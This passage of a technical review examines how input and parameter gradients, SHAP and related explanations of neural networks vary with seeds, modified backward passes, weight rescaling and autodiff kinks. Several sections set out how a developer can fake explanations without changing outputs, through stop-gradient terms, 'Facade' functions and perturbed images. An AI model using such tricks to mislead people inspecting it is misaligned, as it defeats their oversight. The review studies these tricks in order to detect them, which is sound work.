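Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested the role of the starting weights on a larger scale. They trained networks in groups of 100 on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. Some groups varied only the starting weights, some only the order of the training data, some only the dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and some all three. They then compared pairs of networks that had similar accuracy and gave an input the same label, measuring how many of the highest-ranked features their explanations shared.

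For the plain gradient, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, and higher when only the data order or dropout varied. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion (which covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes) followed a similar pattern. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions do not prove that two networks work differently inside.

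The differences between the groups were smaller for images than for tables. Apicella and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the type of network, but they used one type for tables and another for images, so they cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the data. They also suggest that accidental overlap is more likely for images because the top tenth contains more components. That seems mistaken, since two random rankings share on average 10% of their top tenth however many components there are.

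The training settings may also explain the difference. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 100 times higher for images, and this also strengthens weight decay. At the smallest batch size, if the learning rate stayed constant, weight decay would shrink a starting weight unaffected by the data by about 2% over a run on the spoken-letter dataset ISOLET, but almost to zero on CIFAR-10.

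Leftover starting weights cannot fully explain why gradients differ. One of the tabular datasets has 5,000 examples with only 21 measurements each, so it probably has no direction without data. Training from different starting weights must also produce functions that differ on the data itself. Up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images received different labels from at least two networks in a group of similarly accurate ones. Two networks that agree on one image may disagree on a similar one, and their gradients can differ for that reason alone.

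*FlyHack* (2026) compared input gradients across 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, all with the same wiring and training objective, and across six ordinary convolutional networks. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size that differed only in their seed, though there were very few such convolutional pairs. Neither average was restricted to pairs with matching outputs.

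Even so, in the same study, a small input change designed to fool one fly model also fooled another 61% of the time when every change had the same maximum size, and 15% of the time when each change was just large enough to fool the original model. Two models with nearly perpendicular gradients at one input can therefore still respond similarly to some larger changes.

Gradient-based explanations can also agree well when they are summarised over many images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scored image regions with Grad-CAM and measured how the scores correlated between models. The correlations stayed stable when the researchers retrained ResNet50 and InceptionV3 with different seeds. *CASE* (2025) ranked explanation methods by how much their maps changed from class to class, and found the same ranking in five retrained copies of a DenseNet. Neither result shows that individual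 maps agree, because averaging over images can cancel differences that matter to a person who receives a single explanation.

### Evidence from SHAP and LIME

Other recent comparisons use SHAP or LIME, which also depend on a model's behaviour away from the data. This makes the comparisons relevant, though they are not evidence about gradients. Common versions of SHAP test a model on inputs that combine features from different people, such as one applicant's income with another's tax. For a linear model, this gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its distance from the average. In the altered credit model, if a man's income is 0.25 above average and the data has equal numbers of men and women, SHAP would score his income at about 100, his tax at −100 and his gender at 0.9. The manipulation therefore makes SHAP's scores misleading too, even though SHAP uses no slopes here.

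*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores on 24 tabular datasets. It used four tree-based models and one linear model, logistic regression, and considered only cases that all five labelled the same way. In 35.4% of comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their feature scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one. LIME showed a smaller gap in the same direction on five datasets, 0.08 instead of 0.26.

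This can have serious consequences for the person being rated. Two models both rated some defendants as high-risk, but the main reason for the rating was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, and supports this with a test in which two copies of the tree model XGBoost with different seeds agreed perfectly. That test is weak because XGBoost does no random sampling with its default settings, so the two copies were probably the same model. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the tree and linear models, which may account for part of the disagreement between them. A shared model type evidently does not guarantee similar explanations, since in a separate comparison the average correlation between two neural networks was only 0.55, not much above the 0.51 between a neural network and a model of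 another type.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, found much closer agreement on a simulated credit score. The score was a linear formula with four features, and five types of model learned to predict it with low error. Their SHAP importances were all within 14% of the true values, and the only features to swap places were two whose true importances were 24 and 25. Li emphasises these differences, including the change in order. The simulation drew the four features independently, so the data varied in every direction and provided evidence about all of the models' slopes.

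## Which gradients can change when the function is exactly the same?

The models in the last section gave different outputs for some inputs, even if only for inputs far from any real data. If two models give the same output for every possible input, their true input gradients are also the same, but the software can still return different ones if a programmer has changed the backward pass or if the input lies exactly on a kink. The models' parameter gradients can also differ.

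### Treating part of a calculation as constant

A programmer can change the backward pass with stop-gradient, an instruction that leaves a value as it is in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The PyTorch library calls it "detach". Take Swish, a smooth activation function that some current language models use:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(x).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(x)$ works as a gate that lets through a larger share of $x$ as $x$ grows. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Raising $x$ changes both the number that enters the gate and the gate itself, and the true slope adds the two effects:

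$$\sigma(2) + 2\,\sigma(2)\big(1 - \sigma(2)\big) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091.$$

If the programmer writes $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(\sigma(x))$ instead, where sg stands for stop-gradient, the output is still 1.762, but the computed slope no longer includes the effect of $x$ on $\sigma(x)$.

| Backward pass at $x = 2$ | Output | Slope | Slope times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.762 | 1.091 | 2.182 |
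| Gate held constant | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.762 |

The true slope better predicts how the output changes with the input. Raising $x$ to 2.1 adds 0.109 to the output, as the true slope predicts, while the constant-gate slope of 0.881 predicts only 0.088. But multiplying the constant-gate slope by the input gives exactly the output, so this slope can be used to divide the whole output among its causes.

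Stop-gradient can also make the software report a false gradient. A programmer can add $h(x) - \mathrm{sg}(h(x))$ to any output. This term is always zero, so the output stays the same, but the backward pass adds $\nabla h$ to the gradient. With $h = 5x_3$, the lender's logit would appear to have the gradient $(2, -1, 5)$, as if shoe size mattered most. The reported probability and loss gradients would change too, so explaining probabilities instead of logits would not help. The trick is in the code, not the weights, so anyone who loaded the weights into their own code would get the true gradient. Changing the shoe size slightly would also reveal the trick, because the logit would not move.

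### A language model as a linear formula

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applied stop-gradient throughout several open language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Most operations in these models multiply a quantity by a factor that depends on the input. These factors include the gate in Swish, the divisor in a normalisation layer, and the attention weights, which set how much each token takes from the others.

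Golden held all of these factors constant and then computed the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output number with respect to every input number. This "detached Jacobian" has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score possible next tokens. The relative error was around one in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), it was below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers, so the remaining error comes from rounding. The ordinary Jacobian does not come close to reproducing the output this way.

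The formula is exact only for the input at which Golden computed it. At nearby inputs the factors take other values and the matrices are very different, so the later version calls the models "pointwise linear" instead of "locally linear". Golden argues that this matters less for text, because real inputs use only a fixed set of embeddings. Still, the matrices for one input cannot predict the effect of replacing a word, because the replacement changes the matrices too.

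Golden used the matrices to look for concepts in the computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominated each matrix. In the later layers of Llama 3.1, the strongest directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Oakland".

The near-perfect reconstruction is weaker evidence for such readings than it looks, because other choices of what to hold constant would reconstruct the output equally well. The product $y = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(3, 5)$ is an example.

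| Backward pass | Slopes | Slopes times inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (5, 3) | (15, 15) | 30 |
| $x_1$ held constant | (0, 3) | (0, 15) | 15 |
| $x_2$ held constant | (5, 0) | (15, 0) | 15 |
| Both slopes halved | (2.5, 1.5) | (7.5, 7.5) | 15 |

The last three rows all add up to the output of 15, but they give $x_1$ none, all or half of the credit. Llama 3 contains many products of this kind. In its gated layers, Golden held one factor constant, so all the credit goes to the other. Holding the attention weights constant likewise credits the information that a token passes on, but not the computation that determined where it went. These may be reasonable choices, but the accuracy of the reconstruction cannot justify them.

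### Relevance propagation as a changed backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer, can also take the form of a backward pass with different slopes. Suppose neuron $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ with no constant term and outputs $g(z_k)$. Let $s_k$ be the slope that reaches its output from the layers above, and let its relevance be the output times this slope, $R_k = g(z_k)\,s_k$. Now replace the true slope of $g$ by the ratio $g(z_k)/z_k$. For an activation $a_i$ that feeds these neurons, activation times slope is then

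$$a_i \sum_k w_{ik}\,\frac{g(z_k)}{z_k}\,s_k = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\,R_k,$$

which is the rule that Bach and colleagues proposed. For ReLU, the ratio equals the true slope, 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. So in a ReLU network without constant terms, the basic rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input. For Swish the two differ, and the ratio is the gate itself, or 0.881 at $x = 2$.

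In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules for a modern language model as a short list of stop-gradients, none of which changes the forward pass.

| Part of the model | Original | Replacement | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | $g(a)$ | $a \cdot \mathrm{sg}(g(a)/a)$ | The slope becomes $g(a)/a$ |
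| Factor in a product (gated layers, attention) | $a$ | $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12\mathrm{sg}(a)$ | The slope halves |
| Normalisation | $a/s$ | $a/\mathrm{sg}(s)$ | The divisor $s$ counts as a constant |

The second row gives the even split in the product example. Without this split, the total would double at every multiplication, as in that table's first row.

Ernst and colleagues wanted to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, by changing the activations of a few neurons. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect on the logit of the correct answer by multiplying its modified slope by the planned change in its activation. They used modified slopes because ordinary gradients are unstable and earlier work had found that modified ones predict such effects better. Changing fewer than 0.1% of the neurons they considered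 was typically enough to make three language models perform 12 tasks.

That success is only indirect evidence for the modified gradient, because a separate optimisation procedure refined the starting point it supplied. Ernst and colleagues also tested some of the 16 neurons that the modified gradient ranked highest for translation in Llama 3.2. According to the estimate, changing any of these neurons would raise the correct answer's logit, but changing some of them lowered it.

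### When parts of a model compensate for each other

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) changed the backward pass for a related purpose. They wanted to find circuits, the small sets of components and connections in a language model that are responsible for a particular behaviour. A standard method estimates a connection's importance by multiplying its slope by the change in its activation between two inputs. The estimates are wrong when several components do the same job, because each one seems unimportant while the others are present.

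Attention can produce this problem. Each position has a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 2 and −2 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so the output is 0.991. Removing the first position lowers the output only to 0.982, because most of its weight shifts to the second. Removing both lowers it to 0. The output's slope with respect to the first score is 0.0045, although the two positions together supply the whole output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, at least 65 times per input on average.

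Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It computes the slopes of softmax as if the weights were more evenly spread. In the example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the slope for the first score at least triples.
- It treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant. Otherwise, when one component shrinks, the layer enlarges all the others and hides part of the loss.
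- It halves the slopes at multiplications. If an input of 3 enters a product once with weight 4 and once with weight 5, the product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but slope times input gives 360.

The last two changes match the rules for normalisation and products that Ernst and colleagues used, while the change to softmax was new. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps only the connections that a method ranks highest and measures how well the remaining circuit performs. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for the same method with ordinary gradients and 1.56 for a version based on Integrated Gradients. A score above 1 means the circuits did better at the task than the whole model, so it does not show that they reproduce the model's behaviour. On a second score, which measures how far the circuits'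 behaviour is from the whole model's, GIM was about level with the Integrated Gradients version.

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to rank the words of an input, across seven language models and six datasets. They measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the highest-ranked words, and how well those words alone preserved it. GIM scored best in most cases, but a version of relevance propagation for transformers beat it in several.

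The two older changes, the halving and the normalisation change, contributed most. On a set of yes-or-no questions with Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored 0.59 on the word-removal test. The score fell to 0.09 without the halving and to 0.37 without the normalisation change, but only to 0.53 without the softmax change. With one Qwen model on a fact-checking dataset, leaving out the softmax change raised the score from 0.51 to 0.62.

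GIM, relevance propagation and Golden's work change the gradients to make explanations better, whereas the Facade model was a way to make them worse. In both cases, the gradient no longer reliably indicates what the original model computes at nearby inputs. With a Facade, this is because the gradient is the true derivative of an altered function. The other methods leave the function unaltered but calculate gradients that are not its derivative. These gradients can be better than the derivative at estimating the effect of removing a component, which is a large change, but worse at predicting the effect of a tiny one.

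Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the question. Their change to softmax assumes that a disturbance affects all the interacting attention scores together. The ordinary gradient would be the better estimate if the disturbance affected only one score. Anyone comparing two gradient explanations of the same language model therefore needs to know which rules each backward pass used.

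### Rescaling the weights

Gradients with respect to the weights can change even if nobody alters the backward pass. Consider a model with one input and two weights, $y = abx$. The settings $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give $y = x$. At $x = 3$, the slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 3 for the first setting, and 0.3 and 30 for the second.

| Weights $(a, b)$ | Output | Slope for the input $x$ | Slope for $a$ | Slope for $b$ |
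|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (10, 0.1) | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 30 |

The input gradient is $ab$, which equals 1 in both models, so a saliency map or Integrated Gradients would give the same explanation for both. The parameter gradients are all correct, but they measure how the output responds to changes in the weights, and the two models have different weights. Someone who treated a larger gradient as a sign of greater importance would call $a$ and $b$ equally important in the first model and $b$ a hundred times more important than $a$ in the second.

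The difference also matters if training continues. Suppose one training step lowers $y$ by subtracting 0.01 times each weight's slope from that weight. The first model's weights become $(0.97, 0.97)$ and its output falls from 3 to 2.82. The second model's weights become $(9.997, -0.2)$ and its output falls from 3 to −6.00. The two models computed the same function before the step, but afterwards their outputs and input gradients differ.

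Kim studied this freedom in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head computes its scores by multiplying "queries" by "keys", which come from separate weight matrices. Multiplying the query weights by $c$ and the key weights by $1/c$ leaves every score unchanged, but it divides the gradient for the query weights by $c$ and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by $c$.

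Engineers use the size of such gradients to decide which heads to remove when they want a smaller model. Kim proved that rescaling can put the heads in any order without changing the function. Depending on how one writes the scaling factor, a head's combined squared gradient has the form

$$S^2 = A c^2 + \frac{B}{c^2},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the squared gradients before rescaling. If neither is zero, $S$ can be as large as anyone likes. To produce a chosen order, start with the head that should rank lowest and leave it alone. Then choose $c$ for the next head so that its score is higher, and continue up the list. Each head needs its own free scaling factor, which standard attention provides.

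Kim then rescaled the heads of trained text classifiers and compared which three heads had the largest gradients before and after rescaling. In 66 comparisons, each for one layer, the median overlap was 1/3, so rescaling typically replaced two of the top three heads. No predicted labels changed. The expected effect of a training step on the product of the paired weights grew by a factor of 10 to 23, for the same reason as in the small example above.

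In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify film reviews. Rescaling the model before choosing the heads changed four of the 22. After the removal, the model with its original scaling classified 50.92% of the reviews correctly, about as well as guessing, while the rescaled model classified 94.84% correctly. Gradient size was therefore a poor guide to which heads the model could do without, even when nobody had tampered with the model.

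This was the largest of 14 comparisons, and the effects were often much smaller. When Kim removed the three lowest-ranked heads from a single layer, the accuracies never differed by more than 1.47 percentage points. Kim also rescaled the weights deliberately. In eight public models, the query and key weights were only slightly unequal in size, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. But even the mildest rescalings Kim tested changed some decisions, with a gap of 17.89 points on a dataset of paraphrases, though less than one point on the film reviews. Some methods for compressing models also rescale weights without changing the function, so a model's scaling can depend on which software processed it.

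Kim's three remedies remove the dependence on scaling. One multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its gradient. This gives 3 for every weight in the table above, since $1 \times 3$, $10 \times 0.3$ and $0.1 \times 30$ all equal 3. Another first rescales each pair of weights to equal size, which turns $(10, 0.1)$ back into $(1, 1)$. The most direct one switches off each head in turn and measures the change in the output, which requires no gradients. All three selected the same top heads before and after rescaling in all 66 comparisons.

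A stable ranking of heads can still be a bad one. Kim notes that after balancing, both versions of a model lose the same heads, but removing them may still damage the model. Edin and colleagues' objection also applies to switching heads off one at a time, since two heads that do the same job can each look dispensable while the other is still on.

### Equal formulas at a kink

Software can also return different input gradients for two formulas that define the same function when an input lies exactly on a kink. The formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives $x - 0$ for positive $x$ and $0 - (-x)$ for negative $x$, so it always equals $x$, and its true slope is 1 everywhere, including at zero. But each ReLU has a kink at zero, where PyTorch and TensorFlow set its slope to 0 by convention, so the backward pass returns $0 + 0 = 0$ there.

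Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, used this example to construct three programs for the same function:

$$f_1 = x, \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad f_3 = 10f_1 - 9f_2.$$

All three formulas return $x$, but the software reports their slopes at zero as 1, 0 and 10. Replacing 10 and 9 in the third formula with $c$ and $c - 1$ would give a slope of $c$, so a formula that returns $x$ can have any reported slope at zero.

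Choosing a different slope for ReLU at zero would not solve the problem. A slope of ½ would give the right answer for all three programs, but not for $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $x$. If the chosen slope is $r$, the reported slope of this program at zero is $r^2 + r$. This equals 1 only if $r$ is about 0.618, which would give $f_2$ a slope of 1.236. The chain rule requires every step to have a slope, and a step has none at a kink, even if the kinks cancel in the final result.

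Bolte and Pauwels made the same point in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020), where they say that differentiation software acts on programs and not on functions. Their example is a program that returns zero for every input, but for which TensorFlow computes a slope of 1 when the input is zero.

If the kinks do not cancel, the true slope does not exist, and the gradient a program returns is purely a matter of convention. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) gives the example of two programs that compute the larger of $a$ and $b$. When the two values are equal, one program returns $a$ and the other returns $b$, so the outputs match, but the first assigns the whole slope to $a$ and the second assigns it to $b$. Many image classifiers take the largest value in each small window of a grid, and *On the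 numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) shows a real image in which several values in a window tie. An attribution map could then credit either of two equal values, depending on how the maximum is programmed.

### How often kinks matter

In theory, kinks should hardly ever matter if arithmetic is exact. For the usual kinds of network, the software returns the true gradient except on a set of weights with zero volume, so randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing there. Computers round numbers, so this result may not hold in practice.

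In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of rounding in a small network that reads handwritten digits, using 1,000 random settings of its weights. For each setting, they computed parameter gradients on the whole dataset, in small batches of images, once with ReLU's slope at zero set to 0 and once with it set to 1.

| Precision | Settings with a difference on at least one batch | Share of batches with a difference |
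|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits (the usual default) | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

The last column cannot be exact. The dataset has 60,000 training images, so even with one image per batch, at least 0.0007% of the batches must show a difference for 40% of the settings to show one. With batches of 256, the minimum is 0.17%. That is within the reported margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, and differences would still be rare. But when the two gradients did differ, the difference was very large. At 32 bits, it was typically 25 times as large as the gradient itself.

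A rare error can matter in training, which computes millions of gradients. An image classifier trained smoothly when the slope at the kink was set to 0, but slopes well away from 0 made its training erratic and lowered its accuracy. In that network, batch normalisation, which standardises activations, largely removed the effect on accuracy. An explanation of a single prediction uses far fewer gradients, so it is much less likely to land on a kink by accident.

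A guarantee that excludes only a set of zero volume may not cover any number a computer can store, because there are finitely many such numbers and together they have zero volume. In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) showed this by constructing a program that computes $x$ plus a constant but gets the wrong slope at every number the computer can store.

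Lee, Park and Aiken proved that if every neuron in a network has its own bias (an adjustable constant), automatic differentiation software returns the correct parameter gradient wherever one exists. Convolutional layers usually do not meet this condition because many of their outputs share one bias.

The theorem does not cover input gradients. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + b_2)$ equals $x$ when both constants are zero, so its slope with respect to $x$ is 1. At $x = 0$, however, the software reports a slope of 0. The theorem does not rule out this error because the function has a kink there with respect to each constant.

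None of these experiments measured how often input gradients are wrong. Exact zeros are more likely for some inputs than for others. If a network's first layer has no constant terms and black is coded as zero, a completely black image gives every neuron in that layer an input of exactly zero, where ReLU has its kink. Such an image is a common baseline for Integrated Gradients, but it is only one of many points on the path. The language models that Golden studied use smooth activation functions, so they do not have ReLU's kink.

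Kakade and Lee proved that, under certain conditions, software can return a valid slope at a kink using a randomised procedure that takes at most six times as much computation as evaluating the function. Hückelheim and colleagues built a tool for optimisation problems that finds the kinks near an input and returns the gradient on each side. It would be hard to use on a large network, because 40 independent kinks already give about a trillion combinations. For a single explanation, it is usually enough to shift the input by a tiny random amount and compute the gradient again. The shift breaks most exact ties, and a large change in the gradient suggests that the input was on or very close to a kink.

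## Which explanation methods are affected, and which resist?

A tiny shift of the input moves it off a kink, but a Facade model's slopes are misleading over a much larger region. Some explanation methods combine slopes or outputs from a wider range of inputs, and how well they resist misleading slopes depends on which inputs they use.

The toy language with two-word sentences shows the differences. Its original logit is $2x_1$, where $x_1$ stands for "bad" or "good" and $x_2$ for "a" or "the". A developer could add either of two Facades to it:

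- the cubic one from before, $10x_2(1 - x_2^2)$
- a quadratic one, $2x_2^2 - 2x_1^2$.

Both are zero for all four sentences. If we code a missing word as 0, they are also zero when both words are missing. The table gives the attributions of "good" and "the" in the sentence that contains both. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare the sentence to a baseline of missing words.

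| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| With cubic Facade | (2, −20) | (2, −21.2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| With quadratic Facade | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

### Integrated Gradients

Differentiating and averaging are both linear operations, so the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions:

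$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f + g) = \mathrm{IG}_i(f) + \mathrm{IG}_i(g).$$

By completeness, the Facade's own attributions add up to $g(x) - g(x')$, the change in its output between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$. If its output is the same at both points, the attributions add up to zero.

The cubic Facade depends only on the article, so Integrated Gradients gives that word the whole total, which is zero. The Facade's slope falls from 10 to −20 along the path, and the positive and negative parts cancel. Something similar probably protected Integrated Gradients in the BERT experiments. Wang and colleagues report that the sentiment Facade on its own gave the first word 98% of the attribution, so the other words had too little to cancel it. The first word's raw attribution must then be close to the change in the Facade's output. Training had pushed the Facade's class probabilities towards equality,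 so this change was probably too small to outweigh the original model's attributions. For BERT, this argument is only approximate, because Wang and colleagues explained the loss, which is not linear in the logits.

The quadratic Facade also contributes a total of zero, but it gives −2 to "good" and 2 to "the". Adding these to the original attributions moves all the credit to "the". The attributions still sum to the correct change in output, so checking the sum would not reveal the manipulation. Trained networks can have this problem too, since the retraining by Anders and colleagues changed Integrated Gradients as well as the plain gradient.

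A Facade can affect the computed attribution when the integral is approximated coarsely, even if the exact attribution is zero. If software averages the slopes at ten points, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the cubic Facade gives "the" an attribution of −1.55, because the slopes are steepest at the last few points. With 300 points, the error shrinks to −0.05. Using the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives a smaller error still, 0.025. These errors are detectable because the attributions no longer sum to the change in output. Wang and colleagues used ten steps and found that other numbers made little difference.

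Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of a straight path from the baseline to the input. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, this path gives all the credit to $x_1$. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

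Changing the path would not help against the quadratic Facade, because it is a sum of one function per word, so each word's attribution depends only on where the path starts and ends. Changing the baseline from two missing words to "bad" and "a" would help, because the quadratic Facade then contributes nothing to either word, and "good" gets 4 and "the" gets 0. But a developer who knew about this baseline could instead add $3(x_2 - x_1)(1 - x_1^2)$, which is also zero for all four sentences and changes the attributions to 0 for "good" and 4 for "the".

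### When the baseline stays put and the data move

The baseline can change an explanation even if nobody adds a Facade. Suppose the lender adds 1 to every recorded income and lowers the constant in its formula to match, so the logit becomes $2x_1 - x_2 - 3$. The applicant with an income of 1.5 and a debt of 1 now has a recorded income of 2.5, but the logit is still 1 and the gradient is still $(2, -1)$. With a baseline of zero, however, Integrated Gradients attributes 5 to income instead of 3. A recorded income of zero corresponds to −1 on the old scale, so the method compares the applicant with someone poorer than before. A baseline income of 1 would restore the attribution of 3.

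In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel in the input to a network that classifies handwritten digits. They adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate, which left every prediction and weight unchanged. The plain gradient maps stayed identical, but the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros changed. Integrated Gradients gave the same maps as before when the baseline was a black image, made from the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the data.

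They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the constants again. The checkerboard appeared in the explanations for every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried, including the black image. They conclude that the method is unreliable under this kind of change, which seems too harsh. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes how the attributions stay the same if the input and the baseline shift together and the model is adjusted to match. Using a black image with the checkerboard added as the baseline would therefore have given the original explanation. The experiment does show that an innocuous change in data preprocessing can alter the explanations if the baseline isn't updated.

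Kindermans and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and found that it behaves like the method it averages. The shift did not affect its explanations when it averaged plain gradients, but changed them when it averaged Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros.

### Why noise did not protect SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model. For an added function $g$ and normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, that gradient has two equivalent forms:

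$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, g(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

The equality is Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) uses to study robustness to small input changes. The right-hand side contains only the model's outputs, so steep slopes cannot affect it unless they change those outputs.

Suppose $g$ stays between $-e$ and $e$ at all the noisy copies. Its contribution to the slope in any direction $u$ of length one is then at most

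$$\frac{e}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u \cdot \varepsilon| = \frac{e}{\sigma^2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.8\,e}{\sigma}.$$

The quantity $u \cdot \varepsilon$ is the noise in a single direction, so its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however many inputs the model has. The limit is therefore as tight for a photograph as for a loan application, which has far fewer inputs. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives this proof for $\sigma = 1$. A function that jumps from $-e$ to $e$ at the input reaches the limit.

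By the same formula, a Facade can shift a SmoothGrad slope by 20 when the noise is 0.2 only if its output reaches at least 5 in size somewhere among the noisy copies. The cubic Facade's output does. It is zero at the word "the", but 2.88 when $x_2 = 0.8$ and −5.28 when $x_2 = 1.2$. At $x_2 = 1.2$, the merged model's logit for a sentence with "good" is −3.28, so its label flips to negative. SmoothGrad correctly measures a steep fall in the blurred output, but the fall comes from inputs between and beyond the words, which no sentence can produce.

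The training of the Facade for BERT also encouraged equal outputs only on real sentences, so its outputs could differ elsewhere. SmoothGrad adds noise to the embeddings, which means it evaluates the model at points that match no word. For sentiment, the first word's average share of the attribution was 58.9% under SmoothGrad, not much lower than the 67.8% under the plain gradient.

Image classifiers may be harder to manipulate in this way, because a slightly noisy photograph still resembles a real one. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to push its gradient maps to the edges of the picture, the SmoothGrad maps looked clearly wrong only after the network had lost around 10% of its top-5 accuracy, far more than in their other experiments. This result comes from one network, and the retraining targeted the plain gradient. Retraining against SmoothGrad directly might have reduced accuracy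 less.

Noise can even make an explanation worse by pushing pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that up to 12.6% of SmoothGrad's sampling falls outside this range. Suppose black is coded as zero and a developer adds $k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$ to a logit. This term is zero for every valid image, and its slope is zero wherever the pixel is brighter than black. But if the pixel is black, it becomes negative in half of the noisy copies, where the slope is $-k$, so SmoothGrad's result includes an extra slope of $-k/2$. Discarding out-of-range copies would avoid this error.

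### Changing the image instead of the model

All the manipulations so far change the model. Within a single unaltered network, two nearly identical images can also have the same output and different gradients. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for such images by minimising

$$\|h(x + \delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\|^2,$$

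where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ is the one they wanted and $\delta$ is the change to the image. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its explanation looked like that of a cat. They tested six methods on a VGG-16 network, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, with 100 images for each. The changes were hardly visible, no label changed, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001.

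Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. Inputs with the same output are like a contour line on a map. The gradient always points straight across the contour, so where the contour bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short distance. They proved that this change in direction is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance along the contour. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so even very similar images can have very different gradients.

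In a ReLU network the contours consist of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite. Replacing ReLU with softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

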